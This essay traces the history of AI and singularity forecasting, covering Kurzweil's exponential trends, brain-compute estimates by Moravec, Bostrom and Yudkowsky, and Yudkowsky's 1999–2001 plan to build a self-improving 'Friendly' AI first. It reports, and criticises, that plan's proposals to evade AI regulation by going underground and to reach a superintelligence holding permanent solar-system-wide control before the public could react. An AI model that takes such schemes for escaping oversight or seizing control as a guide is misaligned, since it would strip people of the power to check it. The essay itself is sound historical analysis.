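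This is a good reply to Isaac if the earlier trend is real, but the break Nordhaus found casts some doubt on that. If growth before the war was slower and more irregular than Kurzweil believed, there is less of a pre-war trend that the prophecy cannot explain, and government money explains a good part of the later growth. The evidence from other technologies is also weakened by the fact that Kurzweil chose them. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* argues that his examples seem cherry-picked and that he leaves out the many technologies that broke his law. Aircraft speed would be one of them. Even so, the falling cost of reading DNA, which no chip maker planned, probably has something in common with the falling cost of computing. Cheap computers help with both, which is roughly the feedback Kurzweil describes.

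Kurzweil's equations are a stronger argument against inevitability than anything his critics offered. Since dW/dt = c₁c₂NW, halving N, the resources devoted to computation, doubles the doubling time, and reducing N to zero stops progress. Kurzweil listed two resources that drive an evolutionary process, its own growing order and the varied conditions around it, and called both "relatively unbounded". His model also depends on money, which is not on that list, and people decide how much of it to spend.

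The model also gets the effect of money wrong, which makes the trend look more robust than it is. If the growth rate is proportional to N, the resources for computation, then a doubling time that falls from three years to one implies that N only tripled. Kurzweil put those resources at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, and spending on calculating machines in the 1930s was nowhere near a third of that. Spending must therefore have grown far more than the rate of progress did. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues found the same pattern in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), estimating that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The curve stayed straight because the effort behind it kept rising, and progress would have fallen behind if effort had stayed constant.

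Later prices suggest that the effort was not quite enough to sustain the acceleration Kurzweil described. His formula gives a doubling time of about one year for 2015. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) that the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys on graphics processors, the chips that most AI systems run on, doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. Chips designed for AI may have done better, and growth at that pace is still exponential. But growth stopped accelerating in years when nobody was trying to restrain it.

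### Ceruzzi's challenge to the historians

Paul Ceruzzi, a historian of computing at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, thought his profession had dismissed the regularity too easily. In *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (2005), he argued that Moore's law was a hard case for historians who reject determinism. They had learned to look for the social choices behind every machine, yet this technology had followed nearly the same exponential line for over forty years, through great changes in society. Historians could show how companies and governments shaped particular computers, but it was much harder to find anything in politics or culture that had changed the technology's rate of growth.

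MacKenzie's explanation partly answers this. A shared expectation can produce very regular progress, unaffected by elections and fashions, as long as people keep holding it. But accepting this explanation also means granting much of Ceruzzi's argument. For any single chip maker whose rivals were keeping to the roadmap, Moore's law was as much a fact as the price of silicon. The industry as a whole could have chosen a slower schedule, but had no reason to.

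If the trend came from the nature of technology, a treaty to slow chip development would fail even if everybody signed it and kept to it. If the trend came from expectations, the treaty would work once enough firms and governments believed in it, and the difficulty would be persuading them. Kurzweil's data can't distinguish these cases, because nobody tried to slow computing in any of the years he plotted.

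### "Repeal capitalism"

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the main force behind technology is economic, and that to stop its progress we would have to "repeal capitalism and every visage [presumably "vestige"] of economic competition". He argued that machines become more intelligent through "millions of small advances", each of which pays for itself. His example was his own speech-recognition company, where every slightly better version of the software sold more than the last. Customers would pay perhaps a quarter of the price for the previous version, and the company couldn't give away the one before that. The three surviving competitors stayed very close in quality, and a company called Speech Systems, which failed to keep up, went out of business.

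This argument differs from the chart and is in some ways better, because it gives a mechanism that explains why a recession or even a war might do little to slow progress. But it also makes progress conditional, since computing advances because buyers want better machines and sellers fear their competitors, and both depend on what the law lets people sell.

Capitalist countries often limit particular products without abolishing competition. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, mainly because of the noise, and the rule lasted for half a century. Airlines still competed over fares and routes, but none could gain an advantage by offering supersonic flights from New York to Los Angeles. A rule that binds every competitor equally removes the advantage that Kurzweil's argument depends on, at least within the country that makes the rule. Kurzweil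 accepted some narrow bans, such as one on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, which suggests that he didn't think every limit required the end of capitalism.

Kurzweil was also wrong in the other direction, since ending capitalism would not have been enough to stop progress in computing. The Soviet Union had no private chip makers or stock market, yet it built computers from the early 1950s onwards. In the late 1960s its leaders decided to copy IBM's System/360 rather than keep developing their own designs, because they were falling behind the United States and could not let that continue. The pressure came from another state rather than from domestic competitors, and a law that binds only a country's own companies does not relieve that kind of pressure.

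## Singularity dates and the deadlines set by them, 1993–2005

To turn a hardware trend into a date for superhuman AI, a forecaster estimates how many operations the brain performs each second (B), looks up the speed of a current computer (C), and counts the doublings between them. If computer speed doubles every T years, computers will match the brain's estimated speed in T × log₂(B/C) years. The forecaster can take C and T from records but has to guess B and the time programmers will need to turn a fast enough computer into a mind.

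### Counting doublings up to the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the one piece of nervous tissue that engineers could roughly imitate. In *Robot* (1998), he estimated that the human retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, repeated ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. This assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina, and nobody knew whether that was true.

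Moravec had been making such estimates since the 1970s, and in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he described how they changed. His first figure for the brain was 10¹² operations a second, when AI researchers had computers that managed a million. His adviser John McCarthy thought those computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec calculated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million microprocessors and reach 10¹² in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he realised nobody would pay for this, so he suggested twenty years at the spending level of the weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s he gave up on that too, raised his figure for the brain to 10¹³, and estimated that a $10,000 computer would reach it in 2020 or 2030.

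His forecast slipped mostly because he came to expect that people would spend less. The early date required a government to commit billions of dollars, while the late one required only that ordinary computers keep getting cheaper. A date based on cheap hardware looks inevitable partly because it is set late enough that nobody needs to make a large decision.

Money also determined how much computing power AI researchers had in the meantime. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) quotes Moravec's account of why their computers stayed at about a million instructions a second for decades. AI laboratories had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, so a thousandfold cut in spending per machine cancelled a thousandfold gain in computing power per dollar. As a result, the power available for AI research hardly grew for about a quarter of a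 century, even though the price of computing fell on schedule and nobody was trying to restrain AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated when supercomputers would match the brain's processing power, using two figures for the brain. The lower was Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second. For the higher, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get roughly 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Depending on whether speed doubled every 12 or 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. His "wild guess" was that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns to supply the software.

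Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years, so his dates of 2015 and 2024 lie outside the period for which he trusted the curve that produced them. Beyond that, he wrote, forecasters would have to study what is physically feasible, which at best shows "what will happen given that people want it to happen". He was fairly confident that people would want it, because every step towards superintelligence is profitable and there is no obvious place to stop. He allowed that strong political opposition might arise once machines approached the human level, but he expected somebody would probably build them anyway.

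Yudkowsky was 17 when he published his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996. In his mailing-list announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) gave the interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" His calculation ended with the runaway stage that Hanson later criticised, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The figures appear in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, a message of the same month that refers readers to the essay. The brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second and current computers 10¹², a gap of about 17 doublings or 25 years. The shrinking doublings, starting at 18 months, add another three years, which puts the Singularity at about 2025. The writer went on to call these arguments "totally implausible". A later version of the essay, quoted in Papworth (2005), *Eliezer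 S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, gives the date as 2021 and adds, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." Nearly all of the predicted wait comes from assuming that ordinary Moore's law will continue, and the runaway stage accounts for only three or four years.

Eugene Leitl (1996) rejected that assumption in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. He thought computing was "in the saturation zone already" because memory was hardly getting faster, and he put a personal computer at about 100 neurons, or a billionth of a brain. At one doubling every 18 months, closing that gap would take about 45 years. He was right that memory lagged behind, but processors kept getting faster rapidly for years.

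Vinge relied on the same trend but published no calculation. The majority view at the 1992 workshop implied that hardware would match the brain between 2002 and 2032, close to his own range of 2005 to 2030. He said he would be surprised by anything outside his range, and he gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising success within thirty years. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought the singularity would come only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Damien Broderick reports Vinge joking about precision by telling an audience that some fans had formed a 2014 Club and then naming the day, 13 May.

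Kurzweil used different methods to date human-level AI and the Singularity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter critical of him, he often predicts that AI will match every human ability by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the brain at about 10¹⁶ operations a second, expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020, and allowed most of another decade for software. He set the Singularity at 2045 because he calculated that a year's spending on computing would by then buy about a billion times the power of all human brains combined. If he had chosen a million times instead, his curve would have put the Singularity in the late 2030s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, granted that superintelligent machines might exist in a century but thought this less likely than readers of books like Kurzweil's supposed.

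### How far an error moves the date

At an 18-month doubling time, an error of a factor of 1,000 in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the date of hardware parity by 15 years, and an error of ten orders of magnitude shifts it by 50. The two minorities at Vinge's workshop were seven orders of magnitude apart. Counting from 1992, hardware would match the brain in 2007 by one group's estimate and in 2042 by the other's.

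The later date also depends on the trend continuing for 35 more years. Each extra order of magnitude takes another five years of uninterrupted doubling, so if a forecaster has underestimated the brain's computing power, the corrected date relies on a much later part of the curve, where there is less reason to trust it. A 35-year delay matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to hurry.

The hardware arrived roughly when the forecasters expected. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than Moravec's figure for the brain. In 2018 the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory passed 10¹⁷, well inside the range of dates Bostrom had given twenty years earlier. Moravec predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the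 2020s. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,599 graphics card that performs about 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second, though only on work that can be split into many parallel pieces.

Human-level AI did not arrive when the hardware did. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that he had seen no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half. His upper estimate of the brain's computing power also became less certain. The Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate neurons in great detail, implied that a whole brain performs about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, a hundred times the estimate he had said could not be much too low. If enough computing power produced AI by itself, a dramatic breakthrough should have happened between 2005 and 2010.

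Moravec's position holds up better against this. He argued that AI improves as researchers get faster machines, and the progress of the following two decades, made with enormous increases in computing, mostly supports him. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after the hardware became cheap. He took the crossing to mark roughly when human-level AI becomes practical. The end of Vinge's range and both of Kurzweil's dates are still in the future.

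Kevin Kelly suspected that wishful thinking had shaped the dates. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, he proposed that most favourable predictions about technology fall just within the lifetime of the person making them. If that held for AI, older forecasters should expect it sooner. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* includes a check of this against a collection of AI forecasts, which found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted waiting time. Circulating lists of forecasts were also unreliable. One gave 2004 as Bostrom's predicted date for the Singularity, but he had named it only as the earliest year in which a supercomputer might match his lower estimate of the brain's computing power.

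### The deadline in *The Plan to Singularity*

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a project to build an AI that would improve itself until it surpassed people, and an institute to support it. He called the plan an "interventionist timeline" because he wanted to change the future rather than project it. He wanted the project to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Elsewhere he said that his date was a target rather than a projection, and that he might reach 2005 if somebody gave him a hundred million dollars a year.

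To work out how fast the project had to go, he used what he called CRNS time, for "Current Rate No Singularity". This is the year a technology will arrive if work continues at its current pace, nobody intervenes, and no other technology on his list arrives first. He put AI at 2020 and uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) at 2040.

Yudkowsky's estimate for nanotechnology started from Drexler's prediction of 2015, which *Wired* reported in 1995. He combined this with other experts' guesses and adjusted for later developments, which gave him a 95 per cent chance of nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020 and a midpoint of 2012. After reports of laboratory breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. He admitted that he did not explain where the rest of the figures came from.

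The 2010 deadline came from this estimate of nanotechnology, not from any computing curve. Yudkowsky expected armed organisations to develop nanotechnology at full speed and use it for blackmail or attack, probably killing most of humanity, with a real chance that nobody would survive. He thought nanotechnological weapons lacked the built-in limits that made nuclear war unlikely, and he had found arguments in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* convincing. He thought a superhuman AI might be able to prevent such a war, so AI had to come first. If he had expected AI in 2015 or 2030 instead of 2020, the deadline would have been the same, and only the hurry needed to meet it would have changed.

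He preferred 2005 because, by his revised estimate, a project that finished in 2010 would have about an even chance of being too late. Elsewhere in the plan he wrote that the deadline itself might be nearer 2005, and called the prospect of meeting it "damned tenuous". He dismissed uploading as a rival route because it was thirty years behind nanotechnology and harder to speed up.

In the plan, money and effort could bring AI forward by ten or fifteen years, but nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 whatever Yudkowsky did. A reasonable defence is that a small group can add its own work to a field but cannot stop anyone else's. But he also endorsed a rule he called Clemmensen's Law, which holds that the existing social system is good enough to reach the Singularity and that moderate reforms would neither advance nor delay it much. His own version was "Don't meddle" in politics. If a few million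 dollars can bring a technology forward by a decade, funding decisions can also hold one back, as they had held back the computers in AI laboratories.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish predictions of when AI will arrive from plans, which claim that whoever carries them out will succeed. Yudkowsky's target was part of a plan and depended on three claims: that nanotechnology was about ten years away, that it would quickly lead to catastrophic war, and that his project could build a superhuman AI in time. Drexler's date of 2015 supports only the first claim.

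The deadline also affected how careful Yudkowsky thought he could be. He projected that, if nothing changed, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world, and he wrote of the kind of Singularity people got, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all." He argued that people who preferred uploading to AI should not obstruct AI, because the quarrel would make war more likely. This follows if the deadline was real, but if nanotechnology was decades away, there was time to be very picky, and an unsafe AI built in a hurry would have been the greater danger.

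Neither technology arrived. Governments put large sums into nanotechnology after 2000, but most of the money went to materials and chemistry, and by 2010 nobody had built anything like Drexler's self-copying assemblers.

Yudkowsky's dates for the Singularity had meanwhile been moving earlier. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, an exchange from early 2001, a reader observed that the date had gone from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008, before he would have retired or paid off his mortgage. His correspondent advised him to keep paying the mortgage, since the range still went up to 2020, but called 2025 "ridiculously far" past the expected date. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: When Singularity?*, gave a range of 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely.

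Yudkowsky later abandoned this way of thinking. On his website, he described everything he had written in 2002 or earlier as completely obsolete. He said that the kind of Singularity he worked on, an intelligence explosion in which an AI keeps improving its own design, "has little to do with Moore's Law". When that begins depends largely on what programmers understand about minds, and he came to think that computing power was the only one of the factors determining the date that anyone could read off a graph.

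Yudkowsky stopped naming a date but still believed there was a deadline. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he imagined a well-paid research project on an island, where people could study AI without their publications bringing the end of the world closer. Even there, he said, they would be working to "an unknown deadline". Critics could check 2005 and 2010 by waiting for them to pass, but they can't check a deadline with no year that way.

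## The plan to build a benevolent AI first, 1999–2001

Yudkowsky announced that his plan was open to the public in an email of 1 January 2000, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*. He put the same date on *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), which described the people he hoped would carry out the plan. He revised the *Principles* in April 2001. The word "Singularitarian" had previously meant anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky reserved it for people who think it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and who act to make it more likely. Because he was recruiting people to bring about an event that a forecaster who thought it inevitable could simply wait for, he had to explain why their work would matter.

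Yudkowsky called the self-improving program he wanted to build a "seed AI", and he thought no project could afford to write one alone. He proposed to publish the core of an AI system as open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, and to make it so useful to programmers that an industry would grow around it, as one had around the Web. A nonprofit Singularity Institute would guide the work and eventually rent a supercomputer for the final program. He estimated that the institute would need about $100,000 to start, and $300,000 available to be sure of surviving three years.

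Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who helped fund it. He soon added a note to the plan, calling much of it obsolete. The Institute no longer intended to develop its software openly, and a private research team would design the seed AI, because he now thought the job might take fewer resources.

### Superweapon or superintelligence

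Yudkowsky argued in the *Principles* that any intelligent species that survives will sooner or later create a mind greater than its own. He expected somebody to alter a human brain or write an AI within a thousand years, whatever safeguards exist, and he thought evolution would produce a greater mind within a million years anyway. But a young species can also destroy itself, he argued, most likely in a war fought with nanotechnology. He concluded that someone will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that "We can only choose which will come first". He preferred the superintelligence because it could have a conscience, so people could rely on it not to be blindly destructive.

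The long timescales in this argument do little to support his conclusion that people should create a superintelligence as fast as possible. Even if its creation is almost certain within a thousand years, people may be able to put it off for a century, which is a long time to learn how to do it safely.

Suppose that every year there is a small chance a of a catastrophic war and a small chance b of a superintelligence, and that whichever happens first settles the matter. One of them will happen eventually, and the chance that the superintelligence comes first is b/(a + b). If a is 2 per cent and b is 3 per cent, that chance is 60 per cent. Doubling the yearly chance of superintelligence raises it to 75 per cent, but so does halving the yearly chance of war. So even if the only possible outcomes are superweapon and superintelligence, that is no reason to prefer hurrying AI to making war less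 likely. This simple model also counts every superintelligence as a success. If hurrying makes AI more dangerous, reducing the chance of war is the better policy.

Yudkowsky preferred speed partly because people would die during any delay. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day, and he wanted his four living grandparents to survive until a superintelligence could end death from old age. He also thought that only coercion could cause a significant delay, and that it would make the result worse by driving the key technologies into secret projects, probably run by rogue states or terrorists.

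Deaths during a delay count against it if a superintelligence would have prevented them. By Yudkowsky's figure, about 55 million people died each year, or 0.9 per cent of the six billion then alive. Even if only those six billion count, a year's delay is justified if it lowers the risk of human extinction by about one percentage point. If future generations count too, a much smaller reduction is enough. Yudkowsky avoided this comparison by saying that delay "would not alter the fundamental options facing the human species", but delay could change how likely each option is.

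He wrote that even if any superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating one might still be a goal "that all of humanity could share", because it seemed to him less pointless to die creating something better than to die of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He considered this much less attractive than survival. Most people would not find it attractive at all, so they have reason to accept more delay than he did.

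### Why he opposed banning nanotechnology

Although Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology more than any other invention, he opposed banning or even regulating it. He gave four reasons under the heading "Nonsuppression".

His practical argument was that if the industrial democracies slowed or banned nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorist groups would develop it instead. He compared this to refusing to build nuclear weapons in the Second World War, which he thought could have let Hitler or, later, Stalin win. Germany did little to build a bomb, so the comparison supports only the weaker point that a government can't safely assume its enemy isn't working on the same weapon.

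Yudkowsky made an exception for stopping the spread of dangerous technologies. He was "fully in favor" of suppressing the proliferation of nuclear weapons, but he called it suicide to suppress their development. The exception undermines the practical argument more than he acknowledged. To keep more countries from getting the bomb, inspectors track uranium and plutonium, and governments restrict exports of the equipment for making them. Governments that wanted to prevent anyone from developing a new weapon would need similar tools. The main difference is that the countries leading the effort against proliferation already had the bomb. Yudkowsky's rule therefore allows suppression only after somebody has developed the technology, which gives everybody a reason to try to develop it first.

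The second argument concerned relations among technologists. For every person who loves one technology and thinks another will destroy the world, there is probably somebody who believes the reverse. If each side tries to sabotage the other, both lose, and the future passes to organisations with less foresight. Yudkowsky described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by attacking, whether or not the other attacks, although both would be better off if neither did. His answer was a shared rule against attacking. He didn't think such a rule could work for governments trying to avoid a race, though they face the same kind of problem. He had some reason for the distinction, since a few hundred people with common hopes can trust one another more easily than armies can. But he did not argue the point, and rival armies have sometimes managed to cooperate through arms-control treaties.

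Yudkowsky also feared that suspicion of one technology would spread to others. He compared suppression to dropping a match in a fireworks factory, and predicted that a campaign for a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would produce a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill" that also covered AI and brain enhancement. The prediction is reasonable where technologies raise similar fears, as self-improving AI and self-copying machines do. But regulation often stays narrow. For example, the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land did not lead to a ban on new aircraft.

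His ethical argument was that people cannot trust themselves to decide which technologies to suppress. He said he could not presume to know better than the technologists he considered dangerous, and he noted that nanotechnology research might turn out to be necessary for the hardware an AI would run on. He compared steering the future by suppression to steering a car by shooting out its tyres.

Building a superintelligence also imposes one group's judgement on everyone else, and does so far more completely than a ban on one line of research. Yudkowsky could reply that a ban requires force and research does not. He borrowed this distinction from anarcho-capitalism, which condemns whoever starts using force, and he allowed Singularitarians to directly oppose any project that deliberately moved against them. But people who would share the consequences of a failed superintelligence have not consented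 to the risk, so the research may be unfair to them even if it involves no force.

### Keeping the decision away from governments

The plan's rule against meddling in politics had an exception for laws about AI itself. Yudkowsky told his readers to oppose attempts to regulate AI development and to evade any regulations that passed. He thought a complete and enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He expected smaller obstacles, such as cuts in government funding or rules requiring disclosure, and thought a few plausible laws could be inconvenient enough to push the project to Australia or, if necessary, China.

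To prepare for a ban, the project would keep copies of its work in several countries. It would also be able to go underground, with programmers submitting encrypted code under hidden identities. Yudkowsky saw a slight chance that being visibly ready to leave would discourage a ban, since legislators might not want to lose the industry to another country.

He claimed that a ban only moves research abroad and into hiding, and he was preparing to do the same himself. His plan is some evidence that committed people would resist a ban, but it also shows how much they would depend on others. The final program needed a rented supercomputer, and a government that wanted to stop it could regulate the handful of companies that owned one.

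Yudkowsky hoped the question would never become political. If the project could reach the Singularity without that happening, he wrote, "I think maybe we should." His mailing-list message *>H: The next 100 months* sketched how this might look, with a tiny self-copying machine spreading quietly through the atmosphere one morning and the Singularity occurring at two in the afternoon with "No time to panic." His objection to secret development therefore applied to rogue states and terrorists, although the public would have been equally unable to respond to his own project.

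Eliezer Yudkowsky's worst fear within the Singularity Institute was that a board of wealthy donors who had never fully believed in the Singularity would lose their nerve just as the AI was ready. They might insist on unworkable rules modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. When he asked who should decide how to program the AI, he first answered "Well, me, of course", and more generally, whoever understood the AI best. He reasoned that if Singularitarians could vote on the AI's goals, the board, the government and every television commentator could claim a say too. He therefore insisted that the deep questions were "ultimately, engineering questions".

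This is close to Bimber's normative determinism, since a technical standard would settle an ethical question. Engineers have no special knowledge of what goals a machine with power over everyone should have, or of how much risk the public should bear to get one, though they may well be the only people who can tell whether a particular design will work. Yudkowsky recognised the danger of concentrated power, and wanted the Institute to publish its accounts and let dissatisfied staff leave with the source code. These measures protected the engineers from the board but gave people outside the project no way to stop it.

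### From a wise machine to a Friendly one

In 1999 Yudkowsky also wanted to hurry because he didn't think the builders could do much to determine whether a superintelligence was good. He wrote in a message that September that the motives of a sane superintelligence would come "directly from the logic of the Universe", and that its makers could not dictate its ultimate goals. He worried that a misguided group would try to force Asimov's laws on an AI. If he was right, spending extra years on safety would achieve little. Leitl, who had earlier disputed his dates, objected that rushing AI was at least as bad as rushing nanotechnology, and that it was foolish to rely on the first superintelligence to hold back so that everyone else could keep up. Yudkowsky responded by asking what Leitl proposed instead.

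By 2001 Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the builders' role. His book-length paper *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out how to design a "Friendly" machine, one that would be benevolent and remain so as it improved itself. He classed most forms of unfriendly AI as threats to human survival. Drexler praised the paper for beginning to fill a major gap in the picture of humanity's future.

The new view should have weakened the case for speed, because a builder who hurries can now make a fatal mistake. Vinge had raised the problem that competition favours the machine with fewer safeguards. Yudkowsky replied that making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth of the programmer-hours needed to create it. A careful project would therefore lose little time to a careless one, and differences in money and talent would matter more than this delay.

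He admitted that the reply fails if computing power becomes too plentiful. Researchers could then let programs evolve instead of designing them, and Friendliness would take up most of the programmers' effort, so a project that skipped it would finish first. He thought humanity might then survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. Engineers train today's largest neural networks with an automatic process that uses huge amounts of computing power. This resembles the case he feared more than the one he expected.

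The argument for speed also relied on Moore's law. Yudkowsky thought that creating AI would at first take far more intelligence than any human has, but that the requirement would fall as computers improved. The best research team would meet it first, then any good programmer, and eventually somebody might create AI by accident. Better computers would make AI easier to build without making a theory of Friendliness any easier to invent. He concluded that Friendly AI should be built shortly after AI first became feasible.

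This reasoning also supports slowing hardware progress. If computers improved half as fast, researchers would have twice as long to work on Friendliness before the line fell to any given level. Yudkowsky opposed slowing hardware because he thought it was impossible and would leave the world without a Friendly AI when nanotechnology arrived. When others said that "we" should give up AI, he objected that the word assumed a unity people do not have. Even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, he wrote, Moore's law "would keep ticking" and bring it within reach of defiant nations, then of smaller groups, and then of "a lone hacker in a basement". He argued that anyone who claimed they could halt Moore's law should first show that they could rid the world of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

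Yudkowsky had described Moore's law quite differently in his own plan, where he wrote that "we have to ensure" its continuation, since the cost of a chip factory keeps doubling and manufacturers need strong demand to pay for the next one. He worried that ordinary users were beginning to doubt that they needed the fastest new machine. So he too thought the trend depended on buyers, whom a law can also restrict. A ban in one country might make little difference to world demand, which supports his doubts about national policy. But the lone hacker can exploit better chips only if somebody else keeps financing the factories.

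Yudkowsky had stronger arguments against regulating how people design AI. He did not believe any law could guarantee a Friendly AI and also let a court check compliance. It would be like a law requiring modular code, which programmers who did not understand modularity would follow by writing code that only looked modular. He expected politicians to demand unbreakable rules because such rules feel reassuring, and he feared that enforcing one theory would stop researchers from improving on it. He expected the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be best able to make an AI Friendly. He thought a review board would help only if some leading project were less competent than the board.

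The argument about the brightest researchers depends on talent mattering more than money, which he listed as an open question. If money matters more, the richest project will lead, and its staff may understand Friendliness no better than anyone else. His point about verification applies only to rules about an AI's internals. A government can count the processors in a building or forbid projects above a certain size without understanding an AI's goals.

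His alternative was "selective support", which meant choosing a preferred technology and trying to accelerate it. This has an advantage for a small organisation because each supporter helps a little from the start, whereas a campaign for a law may achieve nothing until it wins. The policy was sensible for an institute that could hire programmers but not negotiate treaties. Governments can negotiate treaties, so the same reasoning does not imply that they should limit themselves to funding research.

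### How determinist the plan was

Yudkowsky denied that the Singularity was inevitable. In April 1999 Lyle Burkhead, a fellow member of the Extropians list, asked him whether it would happen regardless of what any particular person did. Yudkowsky replied that it was "Absolutely contingent", because self-copying nanomachines might consume the planet first. But he thought that if any human beings survived, the Singularity would eventually occur, and that without a Singularity somebody would eventually destroy the world. He wrote that there were "no realistic stable states except those two". The *Principles* likewise treated the Singularity as an event that people bring about, not one fated to happen whatever they do.

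Yudkowsky thought people could affect the outcome, but not escape the choice between extinction and superintelligence. This is a strong claim, because it means that even all of humanity acting together could not hold back superintelligence forever. In support, he suggested that if a species could continue indefinitely without creating greater minds, some older one would have spread across the universe and reached Earth. He thought some of those species had probably tried to do this with more discipline than humanity could muster. But the lack of any sign of older species is just as easy to explain if none existed nearby, and Yudkowsky conceded that he could not think of any outcome for an intelligent species that fitted the evidence.

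Yudkowsky did think that a superintelligence could enforce a lasting ban. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he thought it likely that a Friendly AI would become a kind of operating system for the solar system, leaving people free but stopping anyone from attacking others or creating minds to torture. He argued against a world of many independent superintelligences because one would eventually be an aggressor, just as turning over cards eventually reveals the ace of spades. So he expected his plan to end in the permanent, universal control that he thought governments could not achieve. This is consistent, since his objection was to the weakness of human enforcement. But governments can enforce rules well enough to gain ten or fifty years even if they cannot enforce them forever.

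Yudkowsky's method for choosing between actions had no built-in preference for speed. In an appendix to the plan, he described "navigation", in which a planner estimates the probability of each possible future under each action, multiplies it by that future's value, and adds up the results. He illustrated it with two actions. The last column here is 100 per cent minus the sum of his two figures.

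| | Nanotechnological war | Singularity | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Action 2 | 20% | 45% | 35% |

He did not say how good or bad the futures were. If the Singularity counts as +1, a war as −1 and everything else as 0, action 1 scores 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 and action 2 scores 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, so action 2 is better even though it makes the Singularity less likely. If a war also counts as 0, action 1 is better, by 0.50 to 0.45. In general, action 2 is better whenever a war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good.

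Action 2 can be the better choice even if only the Singularity matters. Yudkowsky had said that no third state is stable, so the futures in the last column must end in one of the other two. If a share s of them eventually leads to the Singularity, its total chance is 0.50 + 0.20s under action 1 and 0.45 + 0.35s under action 2. The chance is higher under action 2 when s is more than a third. A cautious policy that keeps the world out of trouble for longer can therefore make the Singularity more likely, which would have been a good argument for restraint on Yudkowsky's own terms.

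He rejected restraint because he estimated that it would make war more likely and the Singularity less likely. He believed that banning nanotechnology would raise the chance of war by giving the lead to rogue states, and that slowing AI would raise it by letting nanotechnology arrive first. A policy with both effects is worse however bad the war is, so he did not need to do the arithmetic. He said he never had, because getting the relative quantities right to within a factor of ten was enough for clear advice. In his own example, though, a difference of ten percentage points in the chance of war is enough to change the answer.

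Yudkowsky used similar reasoning in 2001 to explain the appeal of giving up AI. People may prefer a 5 per cent chance of escaping all danger, he wrote, even with a 90 per cent risk of extinction if that fails, to a policy with a definite 20 per cent risk. Choosing the first option would be a terrible mistake, because its total risk is 85.5 per cent. But if the risk of going ahead is 60 per cent instead of 20, giving up AI is safer once it has more than a one-in-three chance of success. The same arithmetic could support the halt to AI development that Yudkowsky called for more than twenty years later.

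## Bill Joy, Ray Kurzweil and the case for giving up dangerous technologies, 2000–2005

The most widely discussed case for giving up research on intelligent machines came from Bill Joy, who believed Kurzweil's forecasts. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference in the autumn of 1998 and came away with part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Eighteen months later, in the *Wired* cover story *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) proposed relinquishment, by which he meant deliberately limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous. Kurzweil later wrote that, according to The New York Times, about ten thousand articles had discussed it.

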